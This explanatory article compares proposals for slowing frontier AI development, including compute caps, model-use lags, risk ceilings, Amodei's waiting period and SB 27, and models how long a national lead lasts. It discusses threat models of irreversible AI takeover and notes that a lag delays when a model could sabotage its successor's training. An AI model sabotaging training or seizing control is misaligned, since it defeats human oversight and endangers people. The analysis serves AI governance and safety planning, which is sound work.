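Compute floors let capabilities research continue with fewer chips by reserving minimum shares of a company's computing power for other uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70 per cent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities research, while the company keeps earning money from most of its chips.

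A company could use its customers to get round the first floor. For example, an outside firm could generate training data with the company's models and sell it back. The project would ban companies from buying such data or training on customers' conversations. Auditors with employee-like access would check that the customers were real.

The safety floor is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The project would therefore make companies publish the work. A company could still do capabilities research with this 25 per cent, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Chinese developers could read the results too. Publication also discourages companies from using their best code in safety experiments, which could make the research less relevant to their newest models. To limit these problems, the project would start with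 a floor of about 5 per cent, allow some secrecy, and raise the floor once the arrangement worked.

By November, members of the project wanted to limit capabilities research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered capping it at 15 per cent of a company's computing power. The company would log every job on its chips and publish how much computing power went to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Any job that improved capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also helped safety.

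This approach is weak against a company that hides or mislabels its work. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in the longer web version that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent. Other rules have the same weakness. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing down requires records of how computing power is used, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody monitors.

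A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough estimate of the effect on speed. In the formula, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. If it cut this to 15 per cent and its labour stayed the same, its speed would fall to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 per cent of normal. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because AI agents do part of the labour and also need chips.

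A percentage cap also loosens as the company buys more chips. If its computing power doubled every six months, after about a year 15 per cent of the new total would equal the original 64 per cent. Larsen and Dean similarly estimate, roughly, that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year.

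### A lag on the models used for research

A third option would let companies train new models but stop them from using the newest ones to develop later ones. In the project's example, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

A nine-month lag in the models researchers can use would matter more as AI does more of the research. By METR's figure, the length of task a model can manage doubles every 3.6 months, so nine months is 2.5 doublings. If the best model could manage 27-hour tasks, the researchers' model would manage tasks of just under five hours.

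To enforce the lag, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could then present capabilities work as safety work. If that happened too often, the project would drop the exemptions.

Compared with compute floors, the lag would allow faster progress at first and slow it more once models became very capable. If AI did little to speed up research, the lag would barely slow progress, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. The public would probably get new models before a company's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order.

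In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the project posting as elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps on research computing power about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows development immediately and a lag has more effect later.

### A ceiling on risk

The fourth option limits risk directly. Several outside groups, with access similar to an employee's, would each estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a given period. The government would average these estimates and require each company to keep its estimated risk below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. A company could move quickly when its work was safe, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

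The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk ceiling with a period that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it beats top human experts at almost all mental work. In this example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project thinks the ceiling might reduce that chance to around 40 per cent while keeping America ahead of China.

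If three companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each month, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three avoid one in a given month is 0.99^3, or about 97 per cent. Over 17 months it falls to 0.99^51, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

However, a monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk. If a slowdown stretched the period to 30 months and the companies used their full allowance every month, the chance of disaster would reach about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57 per cent a month. Even that would be far more lenient than American aviation rules, which the project notes allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

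A company could evade the ceiling by persuading its assessors that a dangerous model was safe. In July the project still considered this system the best if run well. By the end of November, one of its writers thought it should not be used yet. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to say yes, so dangerous work might continue with official approval.

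Westover also thinks a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments would act too late, because thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it before deployment. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer a six-month lag or a cap on research computing power, perhaps 10 per cent of what companies spend at the end of 2026. A fixed cap would not loosen as companies bought more chips.

### Amodei's speed limits

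Amodei's November outline for legislation includes two limits on the speed of AI development. The first is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The second, according to Parekh's summary, would block the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

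The waiting period is a shorter version of the nine-month lag. By METR's measure, a model 60 days behind one that can complete 27-hour tasks could still complete tasks of about 18 hours. The thresholds are more like the risk ceiling and share its main problem, which is that somebody must decide how much safety is enough. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

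Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to the difficulty of balancing safety against pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait. Safety and security staff can use a new model during the wait.

Several people have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland belongs to that project, so the paper's figures are not independent of Lifland's.

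| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
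| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits gain little time because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day wait, assuming that six more generations of Claude remained before Anthropic lost control and that all progress stopped during each wait. Under those assumptions the company would gain 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37.

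In Lifland's model, Anthropic's training delay barely affects when dangerous capabilities arrive, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a close race, according to Lotz. Both could be right, since a company can fall behind its rivals without the whole field slowing much.

Legislators have started to take up these ideas. In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines a cap on research computing power with a lag. From April 2027, it would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and trained at least one very large model. During the lag, a company could test a new model, sell it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,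 who advised a group that co-sponsors the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

### How long a lead lasts at lower speed

A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. Suppose it is L months of normal progress ahead of its rival, and it slows to a fraction p of normal speed while the rival moves at a fraction q. The gap shrinks by q − p months every month, so the lead lasts L/(q − p) months.

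A leader that is seven months ahead and slows to half speed stays ahead for 7/(1 − 0.5), or 14 months, if its rival continues at normal speed. If the rival slows to 80% of normal speed, the lead lasts 7/(0.8 − 0.5), or about 23 months.

The rival would probably slow down too, because followers copy the leader, so the rival's speed (q) depends on the leader's (p). The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need a year to catch up if America stopped. Closing a seven-month lead in that year would make q 7/12, or 0.58, when p is zero. If q then rose linearly to 1 as the leader returned to full speed, it would be 0.79 when the leader was at half speed.

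| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, if the rival keeps its normal speed | Lead lasts, if the rival slows as described |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a halt) | 7 months | 12 months |
| One half | 14 months | 24 months |
| Three quarters | 28 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total. A leader at half speed for 14 months makes seven months of progress, so it gains seven months, the same as from a seven-month halt. If the rival slows as described, the total gain is 12 months at any of these speeds.

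A gentle slowdown gives researchers newer models to study and the government time to notice a mistake, but a halt is easier to verify. The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the delay for the later stages, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

A government would also want to keep some of its lead in reserve. If it wanted to stay at least two months ahead, it could give up only five months of its seven-month lead. At half speed, against a rival at 0.8 speed, it would have to speed up again after about 17 months.

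The leader can also gain time by slowing its rival. If tighter chip controls reduced q from 0.8 to 0.7, the seven-month lead would last 35 months with the leader at half speed. Amodei calls for such controls in his outline, and Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and can take reasonable precautions.

### What the economic models find

All this time is valuable only if it makes AI safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built models to test how the rules perform when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month period and its 75 per cent risk at full speed, both of which are judgements rather than measurements. The other main assumptions are:

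- The company's computing power doubles every six months.
- At full speed, half of this goes to capabilities research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.
- Four times as much computing power makes capabilities research twice as fast, and better models speed it up further.
- Safety research builds up knowledge that also protects later models.
- No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, which stands for the lead over a rival.

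Gan separates two kinds of danger. The danger from having a model in use grows with every month of use, while the danger from training a more capable model depends on how far capabilities rise rather than how quickly. Slowing down therefore adds to the first kind and leaves the second unchanged, unless the company uses the time for safety research.

Rules that fix how a company divides its computing power, such as a minimum share for safety research, make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the risk but makes the delay hard to predict. If safety research is weak, a company might need years to get below the ceiling, and a rival could overtake it in that time.

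A government that promises both a risk ceiling and a deadline is therefore relying on safety research to progress fast enough. In Gan's example, the final model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If all the company's computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research were less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

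A rule Gan calls "learn-then-replay" works best under this uncertainty. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace. By then it has many more chips, so after a year's delay it could repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The productivity this requires is within 21 per cent of the minimum that any rule would need to keep both promises. At that level, a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe.

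This result is awkward for people who want to slow down without stopping, because learn-then-replay begins with a pause in capabilities research. It also shuts out customers, who in the version with 8 per cent risk lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years. In the model, the company's chips keep multiplying anyway, but a real company needs sales to pay for chips. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

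The benefit of learning first also depends on whether today's findings will apply to later models. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were a poor guide to later ones. If today's models are as poor a guide, a company should do more of its safety research later. Gan finds that the rule becomes less reliable when early research is less productive or its results lose value.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines what a company could achieve without any delay by taking computing power for safety work from customers and leaving capabilities research alone. If most of the extra safety work is done early, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the original risk is lower. With the same limit on what customers lose, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less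 than one further percentage point.

This result is better for anyone who wants to protect a research lead, because the leader loses no research time. But the leader would lose sales, and a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is still enormous. The two papers limit customers' losses differently, so the gap between 51 and 8 per cent does not measure the benefit of a year's delay.

Gan also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who find that when people are uncertain how dangerous a technology is, the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit that changes as they learn more. Amodei's waiting period could work this way, since an agency could lengthen it.

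### A misjudged lead, wasted time and captured rules

A government could misjudge how far ahead it is. Suppose the government plans 14 months at half speed because it believes it has a seven-month lead, when the true lead is four months. If the rival does not slow down, it catches up after eight months and is three months ahead by the end of the 14 months. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because the rival may have strong models that outsiders cannot see.

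The AI Futures Project replies that America could speed up again if China came close. America would have to notice in time, though, and a new frontier training run takes weeks or months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America could recover quickly from a small mistake because it has about nine times as much computing power as China, and computing power can increasingly replace human researchers as AI improves. Parrack also considers two scenarios that would make a slowdown riskier, one in which China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, and one in which export controls fail.

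Companies could also waste the time by collecting data, improving their training methods on paper and waiting for the limit to end. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could leave large amounts of computing power unused for capabilities research, and that progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. Leicht supports pacing over a pause partly because a country that stopped might have to resume from a worse position.

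Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can use the time well. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times, and is moving over 100 technical staff to alignment and security work, according to Parekh. But Anthropic chose to delay, and a company that slowed down only because the law required it might do much less.

The companies might also gain too much influence over the rules. Karpf's worry about Anthropic's influence applies to all four options, since each gives companies something different to lobby for. They would press for lenient assessments under a risk ceiling and for a narrow definition of capabilities research under a cap. Regulators could also use a risk ceiling to punish a company they disliked, while a 15 per cent cap is the same for everyone, which makes favouritism easier to spot. But the cap still favours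 the company with the most chips, because that company can do the most research under it.

### Why pause advocates think a year is too little

People who want a pause object that all these rules gain far too little time. By the calculation above, the rules gain about a year at most, while Lifland thinks many years are needed. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

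People who design pacing rules mostly agree that an extra year is not enough. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their cap would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. The AI Futures Project similarly argues for starting with domestic rules, because China might follow the example and auditors would gain experience before they had to check an agreement between rivals.

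Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is compatible with this view. In the project's example, cutting the chance that humans permanently lose control from 75 to 40 per cent would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would still be high.
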